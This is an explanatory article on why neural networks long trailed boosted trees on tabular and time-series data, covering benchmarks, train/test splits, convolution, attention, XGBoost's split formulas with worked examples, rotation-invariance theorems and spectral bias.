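# Why neural networks succeeded on images and text but lagged on tables and time series

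## The gap between data types and the explanations offered for it

Machine learning fits a model to recorded examples so that it can predict something about new cases. Since about 2012, neural networks have come to dominate such prediction for images and then for text. Older methods lasted much longer on two other common kinds of data, tables and time series. Tabular data are rows of records with columns of different kinds, such as age, postcode and account balance. Analysts mostly used boosted trees for these, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Time series are measurements of one or more quantities in order of time. Forecasters relied on statistical formulas for these, and later on boosted trees too. Much everyday prediction uses these two kinds of data. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists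 credit scoring and fraud detection among the uses of tables, and product demand, staffing and sensor monitoring among the uses of time series.

The gap opened in 2012, when a neural network almost halved the error rate of earlier methods at recognising objects in photographs. Networks soon led most image tasks, and from about 2018 most language tasks as well. For tables, Shwartz-Ziv and Armon (2021), in *Tabular Data*, still found that XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, usually beat four recent networks designed for such data. In forecasting, *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) recounts that pure machine-learning methods did poorly in the M4 competition of 2018. In its successor, M5, in 2020, all fifty of the best entries used machine learning, several of them with boosted trees. Since 2025, networks pretrained on very many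 other tables or series have led the main benchmarks for small and medium tables and for forecasting. By November 2026, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, placed the strongest of them well ahead of tuned boosted trees on two broad collections of real tables. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists three pretrained models that each beat every statistical baseline across 97 shared forecasting tasks. The lag is therefore partly over, and explanations for it have to account for why it ended as well as why it lasted so long.

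### Four kinds of data and what a model predicts from them

| Data | One example | What the model predicts | What the order of the inputs means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | A photograph stored as a grid of coloured pixels | The object it shows, such as a bicycle | Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing |
| Sentence | "The parcel came two weeks late" | The next word, or whether the writer is complaining | Word order carries meaning |
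| Customer table | Age 41, postcode 1060, balance 2,310, two missed payments | Whether this customer will default on a loan | Nothing: the columns could stand in any order |
| Sales series | 12, 9, 0, 14, 31, 28, 11 tubs of ice cream on seven successive days | Sales on each of the next 28 days | Order is time, with weekly and yearly rhythms |

Shuffling the pixels of a photograph makes it unrecognisable, but shuffling the columns of a customer table along with their headings loses no information. Van Breugel and van der Schaar (2024), in *Position*, therefore say that a general model for tables should make the same prediction regardless of column order, such as whether age comes before postcode. Formally, *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), where *x* is one row, *T* reorders its columns and *f* is the model.

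Values in tables also have no fixed meaning from one table to the next, whereas a word means much the same in one document as in another, as Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. The number 41 may be an age in one table, a temperature in another and a product code in a third.

A sales series has a fixed order, like a sentence, but much of what affects sales is not in the series. For ice cream, *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) mentions sales of cones and syrups, past foot traffic, the weather forecast, promotions and holidays. The M5 contest posed this kind of problem at full scale, with 42,840 related series of unit sales at Walmart. Many of these series are full of zeros because a product often sells nothing in a given store on a given day.

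The distinction between a table and a time series is not sharp, because an analyst can recast a series as a table. A sales series, for example, can become a table with one row per day and columns for yesterday's sales, sales a week earlier and today's price. Input columns like these are called features, whether they were recorded directly or computed from other data. Recasting lets boosted trees produce forecasts, even though they have no built-in representation of time.

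### How models learn

A neural network passes its input numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple curve or threshold to each sum. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the errors on the examples. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. For the loan customer, it might start with "more than one missed payment?", go on to "balance below 500?" and end in a probability of default.

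Either kind of model can fit its examples too closely, which is called overfitting. A model with enough freedom can in effect memorise which customers in the records defaulted and still be useless for the next applicant. To detect overfitting, analysts fit the model on one part of the data, the training data, and measure its performance on another, the test data. Most models also have settings that someone must choose, such as the number of trees or layers. Tuning is a search for the settings that perform best on a third part of the data, the validation data.

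The M5 organisers set separate training, validation and test periods (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Teams received 1,913 days of sales. They could submit forecasts for the next 28 days up to five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For the final ranking, they forecast another 28 days without feedback. The organisers warned against using the leaderboard to choose settings, since a team that keeps whatever scores best slowly overfits to those four weeks. Tuning also affects comparisons between methods, because a carefully tuned model can beat an untuned one that is just as good.

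Training data are always consistent with more than one pattern, and a method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions by which it prefers some of those patterns to others. Suppose the records show that customers with a balance of 400 default and customers with a balance of 600 do not. A decision tree places a sharp step somewhere between the two, while a neural network tends to draw a smooth slope. Both fit the records, but they give different answers for a customer with a balance of 500.

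The models discussed so far are trained from scratch, meaning that they learn only from the dataset at hand. Pretraining means first training a network on a large body of other data, so that it can use what it learned on the new task. A language model pretrained on web text, for example, has a grasp of grammar before it receives a customer complaint. For tables, Hollmann and colleagues pretrained a network called TabPFN on around 100 million synthetic tables, hiding some of the labels in each and training the network to fill them in. An analyst gives TabPFN the labelled and unlabelled rows of a real table, and it predicts the missing labels without any change to its weights. Predicting from labelled examples in the input is called in-context learning, and a network that does this on new tables is a tabular foundation model. A time-series foundation model is pretrained on very many series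 and forecasts a new one without training on it.

### Random, temporal and grouped splits

The right test data depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 142 tables, illustrates this with two people who have the same record of card transactions. Alice wants to identify past fraud for investigators to follow up, while Bob wants to block fraudulent transactions as they arrive.

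Alice can test her model on a random sample of held-out transactions, because the ones she will investigate come from the same period as her training data. Bob needs a temporal split, in which every test transaction is later than all the training data. With a random split, his training data would include transactions from the hours just before and after each test case, perhaps from the same wave of fraud. He won't have that help when the model runs live. This is called leakage, where information available in training but not in use makes test scores too good. A temporal split would make Alice's model look worse than it is for her purpose.

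If the bank wants to judge customers it has never seen, the right choice is a grouped split, which puts all of a customer's transactions in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model can score well by recognising the customer. A medical model meant for a new hospital likewise needs a split by hospital.

The way the data is split can determine which method appears to win. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models that predict a ship's fuel use from sensor readings taken every second. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Under a random split, two tree-based models, random forest and XGBoost, scored 0.99 and 0.98, while four linear models scored between 0.71 and 0.80. When the models were trained on the earliest 80% of the record and tested on the last 20%, the ranking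 reversed. Under the random split, the training data had included readings from just before and after nearly every test reading, so the trees only had to fill small gaps. The study covers one ship and uses default settings for every model, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how often it is.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have offered five main explanations for the gap. These are compatible, and a single paper often combines several, so it helps to work out what we should expect to see if each one is right.

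One explanation is that images and text have spatial or sequential structure that engineers could build into networks. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filter everywhere in the picture, so it has to learn only once what an edge looks like. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, argue that a counterpart is hard to find for tables, with their mixed columns, small samples and extreme values. If this explanation is right, a convolutional network should lose much of its lead when the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way. Networks should also do comparatively well on tables whose columns do have neighbours, such as a spectrum with one column per wavelength. But on its own, the explanation predicts something like a tie on tables, not a win for tree-based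 models, because it only removes the networks' advantage. It also doesn't easily explain the lag on time series, which have an order that networks could exploit well before 2018.

Boosted trees may suit tables unusually well. A tree splits on one column at a time, can leave out columns that do not help, and can fit abrupt changes. Grinsztajn and colleagues think these properties help because tables contain many uninformative columns and relations that jump instead of sloping. If so, the trees' lead should shrink when an experimenter smooths the relation to be learned, removes the uninformative columns, or blends the columns into weighted sums. More tuning of the networks should not be enough to eliminate that lead. In forecasting, trees should be strongest where each series comes with extra columns, such as prices and promotions, and weaker on a bare series of numbers. A network that acquired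 similar properties in another way should be able to catch up.

One explanation is that tables and time series lacked a large shared body of data for pretraining. Text and image models learned from trillions of words and billions of pictures before being applied to a particular task. Hollmann and colleagues note that 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, had fewer than 10,000 rows, and van Breugel and van der Schaar add that privacy and ownership keep data from whole fields, such as medicine, out of public collections. If this explanation is right, networks trained from scratch should continue to trail, especially on small tables, and pretrained networks should close the gap there first. It is less clear exactly what was missing. Van Breugel and van der Schaar also cite TabLib, a collection of 627 million tables published in 2023, so a shortage of tables cannot have been the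 obstacle since then. If synthetic tables turn out to be enough for pretraining, the main thing missing was a way to pretrain across dissimilar tables, rather than real data.

One explanation is that tables lacked the shared benchmarks that images and text had. Image researchers had ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs, and language researchers had GLUE, a shared set of tests, so everyone could see whose model was better and build on it. Papers on tables each chose their own datasets. When Shwartz-Ziv and Armon ran four published networks on eleven datasets, nine of them taken from the papers behind three of the networks, each network mostly did best on the datasets from its own paper and clearly worse on the others. If poor comparison held the field back, published gains should shrink when outsiders repeat the experiments with equal tuning, and real progress should speed up once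 a shared benchmark exists. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously maintained benchmark for tables, but pretrained networks were already arriving by then, so any speed-up is hard to attribute to the benchmark. The explanation fits forecasting less well, because forecasters have had public contests since the M competitions began in 1982, decades before networks did well in them.

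Widely shared benchmarks can still fail to test what matters in practice. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets common in research on tables and found leakage in 11. Another 53 contained data collected over time that might drift, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a temporal split. The typical dataset in earlier benchmarks had between 10 and 23 features, compared with 261 in the eight industrial datasets assembled for *TabReD*. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) criticizes forecasting benchmarks for rarely reporting running cost, delay, or how a model copes when the process behind a series suddenly changes.

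If this mismatch explains the gap, we would expect rankings to change when benchmarks become more like real use, and companies to keep using older methods in some cases where published scores favour newer ones. The mismatch alone doesn't determine which methods a more realistic benchmark would favour. Most of the newer network designs that Rubachev and colleagues tried lost their advantage on the industrial tables, where boosted trees and fairly simple networks did best. But XGBoost's margin also shrank when they replaced random splits with temporal ones.

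## Theory: what convolutions, attention and boosted trees assume about data

In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind in a neural network, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each pair of input and output. This layer assumes very little about how its inputs relate to one another. The networks that succeeded on images and text assume more, while boosted trees make different kinds of assumptions. We can state these assumptions mathematically and, in simple cases, calculate how much more data a model needs when it makes the wrong one.

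### Convolution: locality and weight sharing

Suppose a layer turns a 32 × 32 greyscale photograph into a 32 × 32 map of its vertical edges. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so a fully connected layer needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights.

A convolution needs nine. It assumes locality, meaning that each cell of the map depends only on the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around the same spot. That leaves nine weights per cell, or 9,216 in total. It also assumes that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in the picture, and therefore uses the same nine weights for every cell (weight sharing). These nine weights form a filter, and the value of a cell is

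*h*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) · *x*(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*)

where *x* is the photograph, *w* is the filter, and *a* and *b* each run over −1, 0 and 1. Designers usually add a border of zeros so that pixels at the edge have a full patch too.

A filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right gives 0 on an even patch of sky and a large number at a vertical edge where dark meets light. A convolution applies this same filter across the whole picture, while a fully connected layer needs different weights to detect the same edge in each part, according to course notes from the University of Pisa.

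Weight sharing also makes convolution translation equivariant, meaning that if the input shifts, the output shifts by the same amount. If *S* shifts an image *x* three pixels to the right, then conv(*S*(*x*)) = *S*(conv(*x*)), except near the border. Later layers can then discard the position, for example by taking the largest value in the output grid, so that the network can recognize a bicycle anywhere in the image.

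The small number of weights doesn't fully explain why convolution helps. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one by setting most of its weights to zero and making the rest repeat. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) conclude in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the difference must lie in which solution training finds, and they construct a task to prove it. Each example is a list of random numbers, and its label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A fully connected network trained by the usual methods needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length. A convolutional network needs only a fixed number, however long the list is.

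Locality and weight sharing each reduce the number of training examples a network needs. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) studied an artificial image made of *k* patches with *d* pixels each, where the pattern that determines the label can appear in any patch. A convolutional network needs on the order of *k* + *d* examples. A network with local connections but no weight sharing needs at least on the order of *kd*, and a fully connected network needs at least on the order of *k*²*d*. With 16 patches of 9 pixels, these come to 25, 144 and 2,304 examples, ignoring constant factors.

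### Attention and the order of words

Strict locality suits text less well. In "The parcel came two weeks late", the word "late" describes a parcel four words back, and in a longer sentence it could be twenty words back. Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind modern language models, lets the words themselves determine which of them to combine. The network computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The output for word *i* is a weighted average of all the values:

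output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *v*(*j*), with *a*(*i*, *j*) proportional to exp(*q*(*i*) · *k*(*j*) / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights *a*(*i*, *j*) for each word *i* add up to 1. A word whose key matches the query of "late" contributes a lot to the output for "late", however far apart the two words are.

Attention by itself ignores order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three outputs in a different arrangement. Designers therefore add position codes, which are numbers that mark each word's position or the distance between two words. With these codes, attention assumes that order and distance carry information and that any word may matter to any other. It also uses the same weights to compute the queries, keys and values at every position. These assumptions are looser than convolution's, so attention has more to learn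 from the data.

Table columns offer neither kind of structure. A filter sliding across a customer table would apply the same pair of weights to age and postcode, then to postcode and balance. There is no reason a good weight for age should also suit balance. The columns could also stand in any order, so both the pairs and the positions that a position code would record are arbitrary.

Designers can instead give each column its own learned representation and leave out the column order. FT-Transformer, one of the networks that Grinsztajn and colleagues tested, does this and uses attention. Attention is then a reasonable way to combine columns, but the network still has to learn from the data which columns belong together. For images, the pixel grid supplies much of that information before training starts.

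A convolutional filter can slide along the days of a time series as it does along the pixels of an image. Using the same weights at every position assumes that a pattern means the same thing whenever it occurs. This is plausible for a weekly rhythm in ice-cream sales, but less so when sales shift to a new level after a rival shop opens. Data can also be scarce, since ten years of monthly records contain only 120 values. Theorists have studied whether attention can improve on a linear formula for series in which each value depends on the last few.

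### How gradient boosting builds its trees

Boosted trees make no use of neighbouring inputs. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, and Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, set out the version of this idea that became the standard tool. Write ŷ for the current prediction for a row. The next tree *f* sends the row to one of its end points, or leaves, and adds the number *w* stored there:

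new ŷ = old ŷ + *f*(*x*)

XGBoost looks for the tree that makes the following total as small as possible:

Σ loss(*y*, old ŷ + *f*(*x*)) + γ*T* + ½λ Σ *w*²

The first sum runs over rows and measures how wrong the new predictions are. The other two terms penalise complexity. *T* is the number of leaves, γ is the penalty for each leaf, and λ sets how strongly large leaf values are penalised.

The loss can be hard to work with, so XGBoost approximates it with a parabola near the current prediction ŷ. For each row, it computes the slope *g* and the curvature *h* of the loss at ŷ. Adding *w* to the prediction changes the loss by about *gw* + ½*hw*². If the loss is half the squared error, ½(*y* − ŷ)², then *g* = ŷ − *y* and *h* = 1, so *g* is the current error *y* − ŷ with its sign reversed.

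All the rows in a leaf receive the same *w*. Let *G* be the sum of their slopes and *H* the sum of their curvatures. The leaf contributes

*Gw* + ½(*H* + λ)*w*²

to the total. This is smallest where its derivative, *G* + (*H* + λ)*w*, equals zero, which gives the leaf value

*w* = −*G* / (*H* + λ)

With squared error and λ = 0, this is the average error of the rows in the leaf. A positive λ pulls it towards zero, most strongly in leaves with few rows.

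Putting this *w* back into the formula shows that the leaf lowers the total by ½*G*²/(*H* + λ), before the charge γ. A split replaces one leaf with two, left (L) and right (R), so its gain is

½ [ *G*L²/(*H*L + λ) + *G*R²/(*H*R + λ) − *G*²/(*H* + λ) ] − γ

To find the best split, XGBoost sorts the rows by the first column and moves a dividing line along them, updating the sums and computing the gain at each step. It does the same for every other column and keeps the split with the highest gain. Then it repeats the search inside each new leaf. Trying every possible tree would take far too long, so XGBoost works greedily, picking the best current split without looking ahead. On very large tables, it tests only a limited set of dividing lines, spaced by percentiles.

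The same formulas work for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a leaf holds ten loan customers, eight of whom defaulted, and the model so far gives each a default probability of 0.5. For the usual classification loss, *g* is the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 for a default) and *h* is *p*(1 − *p*). Then *G* = 5 − 8 = −3 and *H* = 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. With λ = 0, the leaf value is 1.2, which raises the default probability to 0.77. With λ = 1, the leaf value is 0.86 and the probability rises only to 0.70.

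XGBoost multiplies each new tree's output by a learning rate, a number below 1. Each tree then corrects only part of the remaining error, and later trees can reduce it further.

### Two rounds worked by hand

Suppose a boosted tree model has four training rows, with *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and *y* = 10, 12, 30, 32. The loss is half the squared error, each tree has a single split, the learning rate is 0.5, and λ = γ = 0. The starting prediction is the mean of *y*, 21.

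| | *x* = 1 | *x* = 2 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target *y* | 10 | 12 | 30 | 32 |
| Starting prediction | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Error *y* − ŷ | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 |
| Prediction after round 1 | 16 | 16 | 26 | 26 |
| Error *y* − ŷ | −6 | −4 | 4 | 6 |
| Prediction after round 2 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

The tree can split the rows in three places. Splitting between *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 gives *G* = 20 on the left and −20 on the right, with *H* = 2 on each side, so the gain is ½(400/2 + 400/2 − 0) = 200. Splitting off only the first or last row gains 80.7. The tree therefore splits in the middle, with leaf values of −10 and +10. The learning rate halves these values, so the predictions move from 21 to 16 on the left and 26 on the right.

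In the second round the middle split again has the largest gain, 50 against 24. The leaf values are −5 and +5, so the predictions move by 2.5, to 13.5 and 28.5. The third round makes the same split. By the fourth, the difference between the two halves has shrunk so far that splitting off one of the end rows gives a larger gain, and the model starts to predict different values for *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, or for *x* = 3 and *x* = 4.

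A sum of such trees is always a step function. After two rounds the model predicts 13.5 for every *x* below the split and 28.5 for every *x* above it, including *x* = 5 and *x* = 500. If *x* is the day and *y* is a growing quantity, the forecast stays flat from the last day onwards. Forecasters who use boosted trees therefore often train them to predict changes or ratios rather than the level.

### Rescaling, missing values and useless columns

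When a boosted tree searches for a split, it uses only the order of the values in a column. Replacing *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 with 1, 10, 100, 1,000 leaves the sorted rows, the gains and the leaf values unchanged. The same holds for any monotone rescaling, such as taking logarithms of account balances. Only the prediction for a new row whose value falls between two training values can change, because the split threshold may move within that gap. A neural network multiplies each input by a weight, so a single balance of ten million can swamp the other columns unless someone rescales the inputs first.

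Chen and Guestrin also gave XGBoost a rule for missing values. At each split, the program tries sending all rows with a missing value to the left and then to the right, and keeps the direction with the higher gain. Suppose the example had a fifth row with *y* = 31 and no *x*, and all five predictions started at 21. Sending that row left gives the middle split a gain of 106.7, and sending it right gives 240, so the program sends it right. If customers who leave the income box empty default more often, the trees can learn this. A standard network needs a number in every input, so the analyst has to choose a value to replace each missing one.

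These conveniences save work, but they can't explain all of the trees' lead. In their main comparison, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that trees still outperformed neural networks after they removed every missing entry and rescaled the networks' input columns by rank to fit a bell curve.

Useless columns may matter more. Splitting on a column unrelated to the remaining errors usually offers little gain, so the search passes over it and its values don't affect the prediction. This protection depends on having enough rows. In the four-row example, a column of random numbers has a one-in-three chance of separating the two low targets from the two high ones, matching the real column's gain. With ten random columns, at least one will almost certainly do so. With twenty rows, ten low and ten high, each random column's chance falls to about one in 92,000.

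### Ng's theorem on irrelevant columns

Fully connected networks have no comparable way to ignore a column, and *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proved how much this can hurt their performance. The proof relies on rotating the data. Suppose a table has two columns, age and balance, scaled to a similar range. If you plot each customer as a point and rotate the plot by 45 degrees, the new columns are roughly the sum and the difference of age and balance. No information is lost, because rotating the plot back restores the original table.

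A learning method is rotation-invariant if applying the same rotation to the features of the training and test rows doesn't change its predictions. In symbols, *L*[*MS*](*Mx*) = *L*[*S*](*x*) for every table *S*, row *x* and rotation *M*, where *L*[*S*](*x*) is the prediction for *x* after training on *S*. For randomized methods, the two sides must have the same probability distribution.

A fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent meets this definition, provided its random starting weights favour no direction. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The first layer receives each row only as weighted sums of its inputs, and these sums stay the same if the rows and the weights are rotated together. Each training step changes a unit's weights by multiples of the training rows, so the weights stay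 rotated with the data. Trees that split on one column at a time are not rotation-invariant, because a split on age is no longer a split on one column after the rotation.

Logistic regression is a standard formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability. Analysts often add a penalty that keeps its weights small, and the choice of penalty determines whether rotating the data affects the model. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. For example, the weights (1, 0) use only the first column, and a 45-degree rotation turns them into about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares is still 1, but the sum of absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. An L1 penalty therefore favors models that rely on few columns, while an L2 penalty is unchanged by the rotation.

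Ng compared how many training rows different methods need when only a few of *n* columns matter. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty can learn from a number of rows that grows with log *n*. But for any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem where the label depends only on whether one column passes a threshold, and the method still needs a number of rows at least proportional to *n*/ε to reach an error rate of ε. For a fixed ε, going from a thousand columns to a million multiplies *n*/ε by a thousand but only doubles log *n*.

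The argument has three steps:

1. Among all straight boundaries through *n*-dimensional data, at whatever angle, some are hard to find. A classical result in learning theory shows that, for any learning method, there is a boundary and a distribution of rows for which the method needs at least on the order of *n*/ε rows.
2. Rotate the data so that the direction at right angles to this boundary becomes the first column. The label now depends on whether the first column exceeds a threshold, and every other column is irrelevant.
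3. A rotation-invariant method makes the same predictions before and after the turn. It therefore needs just as many rows for the simple one-column problem as for the hard one.

Ng also ran a simulation with 100 training rows and up to 1,000 columns, only one of which was relevant. As the number of columns grew, the error stayed low with the L1 penalty but rose towards 50%, the same as random guessing, with the L2 penalty.

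Most business tables have far more rows than columns, however. Warmuth and colleagues point out that the earlier lower bounds for simple problems of this kind become empty once there are as many examples as columns, because even a rotation-invariant method can then work out the relevant column exactly. That holds only for data without noise. When the target is one column plus noise of variance σ², and there are *m* rows per column, they show that the extra error of any rotation-invariant method is at least

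((*d* − 1)/*d*) · σ²/(σ² + *m*)

where *d* is the number of columns. Their proof treats the method as if it had to hedge against every possible rotation of the problem at once. With 100 columns, 1,000 rows and noise as strong as the signal, the extra error is at least 9% of the signal's variance. With 10,000 rows the bound falls to about 1%. The disadvantage should thus be largest in small or noisy tables.

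*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to yes-or-no labels. A bank, for example, sees whether a customer defaulted, but not that the customer's risk of default was 20%. If the true probabilities were known, having more rows than columns would be enough for a rotation-invariant method. With yes-or-no outcomes, its excess loss is at least on the order of (*d* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is now the number of rows. A simple alternative achieves *s* log *d*/*n*, where *s* is the number of relevant columns. For a table with 261 columns, typical of the industrial datasets of Rubachev and colleagues, of which three are relevant, the numerators are 260 and about 17. These figures leave out constant factors, and the proof assumes bell-curve inputs with uncorrelated columns.

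The simple alternative is also a small network trained by gradient descent. It replaces each input weight *w* with a product of two weights, *u* × *v*, which breaks the rotation invariance. Large weights then grow faster than small ones, so training picks out the relevant columns before it fits the noise. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that passing each column through its own small layer before mixing it with the others also breaks rotation invariance. The theorem therefore applies to a common type of network, not to all networks.

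It doesn't strictly apply to many of the networks that researchers have tested on tables. Li and colleagues show that Adam, a widely used training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, preserves only the weaker symmetry under reordering of columns. But Adam can still be bad at ignoring irrelevant columns. In the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed, it moved away from solutions with few relevant columns and learned the noise before the signal.

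### Spectral bias

The shape of the relation between columns and target also matters. Any reasonable curve can be written as a sum of waves, with slow ones for the broad trend and fast ones for sharp detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that networks learn the slow waves first, a tendency they named spectral bias.

The main experiment trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the range and the fastest completed 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were up to ten times as large. Randomly disturbing the weights of a trained network degraded its fit to the fast waves first.

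Part of the reason is that fast waves are steep. A wave with 50 cycles has a maximum slope ten times that of a wave with 5 cycles and the same height. The networks in the experiment use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their output consists of straight pieces. The size of the weights limits how steep these pieces can be, and training enlarges the weights only gradually. Rahaman and colleagues also derived how fast the remaining error shrinks at each frequency. This speed falls at least in proportion to the frequency, so a wave with ten times as many cycles takes roughly ten times as long or more to learn.

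Formal proofs of spectral bias cover a narrower range of networks than measurements do. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) traces the proofs to two-layer networks with very many units, where they at first covered only evenly distributed inputs. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same bias in modern image classifiers, which still work well. The bias may even help with images, since two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing.

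Tables give less reason to expect smoothness. A discount may begin at age 65, and product codes 41 and 42 may have nothing in common. *Closing the Gap on Tabular Data with Fourier and Implicit Categorical Features* (Dragoi, Gogianu and Burceanu, 2026) describes a dataset on eye movements in reading whose columns include assignment, line and word numbers. These are stored as numbers but act more like names. A tree can isolate assignment 7 with two splits, whereas a network has to learn a function with a narrow peak between 6 and 8.

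Beyazit, Kozaczuk and colleagues (2023), in *An Inductive Bias for Tabular Deep Learning*, found that many of the tables they examined had more of their variation at high frequencies than several well-known image datasets. Replacing the values in each column with their ranks, which would make almost no difference to a tree, lowers the frequencies by stretching out crowded regions. On MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, ranking cut the high-frequency content from 16.24 to 0.34 on their measure and raised a network's accuracy from 90.8% to 95.0%. On a bank marketing dataset, it cut the high-frequency content by more than half, but accuracy fell from 90.6% to 90.4%. Smoother targets are thus easier for networks in some cases, but ranking also discards the distances between values, which can be informative.

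Spectral bias also depends on design choices. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find replacements for ReLU that suit a given dataset. For image classification, the search found functions much like those already in use. For tables it found more irregular ones, and networks that used them caught up with boosted trees on a set of 16 tables. Years of trial and error on images may have left researchers with default settings that suit images.

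### From theorems to real tables

All of these results depend on conditions that a real table may not meet. Ng's theorem is a worst-case bound, so it shows that a hard problem exists but not how often such problems occur in practice. Li and colleagues note that the hard problem can also differ between training methods. Warmuth and colleagues avoid this by proving their bound for one fixed problem, but that problem has a linear target and inputs with no preferred direction, whereas real columns are often correlated and skewed.

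Trees' assumptions can also fit the data poorly. Suppose a table has columns for debt and income, both spread evenly between 0 and 1, and customers default when their debts exceed their income. The boundary is a diagonal line, which a network can represent with a single weighted sum. A tree has to approximate it with a staircase. Ten equal steps misclassify 2.5% of customers, and halving that error takes twenty steps. If an analyst adds a column for debt minus income, the tree needs only one split. The choice of columns therefore helps determine which method's assumptions fit better, and people who prepare business tables often create columns that are informative on their own.

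Universal approximation theorems are sometimes cited as a reason to expect networks to do well on any data, but they cannot explain why networks and boosted trees perform differently. The theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, and boosted trees can do the same with enough small steps. The theorems don't establish how many rows either method needs or whether training will find the right weights.

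Results on real tables don't fit the theory neatly either. *MultiTab* (2025), a benchmark that sorts datasets by properties such as how irregular the target is, found that all classes of model did worse on irregular targets and that XGBoost had one of the largest drops. Networks that compare each new row with similar training rows had smaller drops. If irregular relations were the main reason for the trees' lead, boosted trees should have held up best on these targets. Teney and colleagues found that the best degree of complexity varied from table to table, and that ordinary ReLU networks did quite well on some.

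Even on tables, a smooth guess may well be the better one when there are only a few hundred rows, because an irregular pattern is then hard to tell from noise. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first version of the model of that name, describes the functions the model learns as rather smooth, especially when it has few training rows. The model's preference for simple explanations comes from the synthetic tables used to pretrain it. A table's row count, noise level and number of relevant columns are properties of the data that cannot be derived from theorems about learning methods.

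## Controlled experiments that change the data or the model

Researchers have changed one property of the data or the model while keeping the rest fixed, to measure how much useless columns and irregular targets reduce a network's accuracy on real tables. If one method's lead shrinks after the change, that property probably accounted for part of the lead.

### A benchmark of 45 tables

Grinsztajn and colleagues first measured the gap they wanted to explain, using 45 tables from a range of fields and limiting each training set to 10,000 rows. They tested three tree-based models: XGBoost, a second boosted-tree program, and random forest, which averages many independently trained trees. They also tested four neural networks: a plain fully connected network, a version of it with shortcuts between layers (a ResNet), FT-Transformer, and SAINT, which applies attention to rows as well as columns.

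They tuned each model on each table with about 400 random combinations of settings, starting with the defaults. They then shuffled the order of these trials 15 times to estimate how well each model would have done with fewer trials.

The tree-based models performed better at every budget, and the gap was still wide after 400 trials. Each trial generally took longer for the networks, even though they ran on graphics processors and the trees ran on ordinary ones. Most of the gap remained when the tables had only numerical columns, so columns of categories, which people often blame for the networks' difficulties, explained only a small part of it.

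More tuning of the usual settings was therefore not enough to close the gap, though a wider search might do better. Grinsztajn and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a plain network, tuned over 13 techniques for limiting overfitting, competed with XGBoost after half an hour of tuning for each. Some of the network's best results came from tables of game positions, which Grinsztajn's benchmark excludes.

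### Smoothing, useless columns and rotation

The next experiments used only classification tables with numerical columns. To test whether networks lose because their predictions are too smooth, Grinsztajn and colleagues smoothed the training labels, replacing each with a weighted average over the training rows that gave similar rows the most weight. They did not change the test labels. This kind of averaging works poorly with many columns, so they kept only the five most important columns of each table. Even light smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the tree-based models but barely affected the networks. The trees had been using fine detail in the labels that the networks had not learned.

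On a table about electricity, for example, with default settings and the two most important columns, a random forest reached 85% accuracy and a plain network 80%. The forest had learned an irregular pattern along the date column that the network did not learn. Because the pattern is tied to particular dates, this part of the forest's lead would probably disappear if the models were tested on later dates than those they were trained on.

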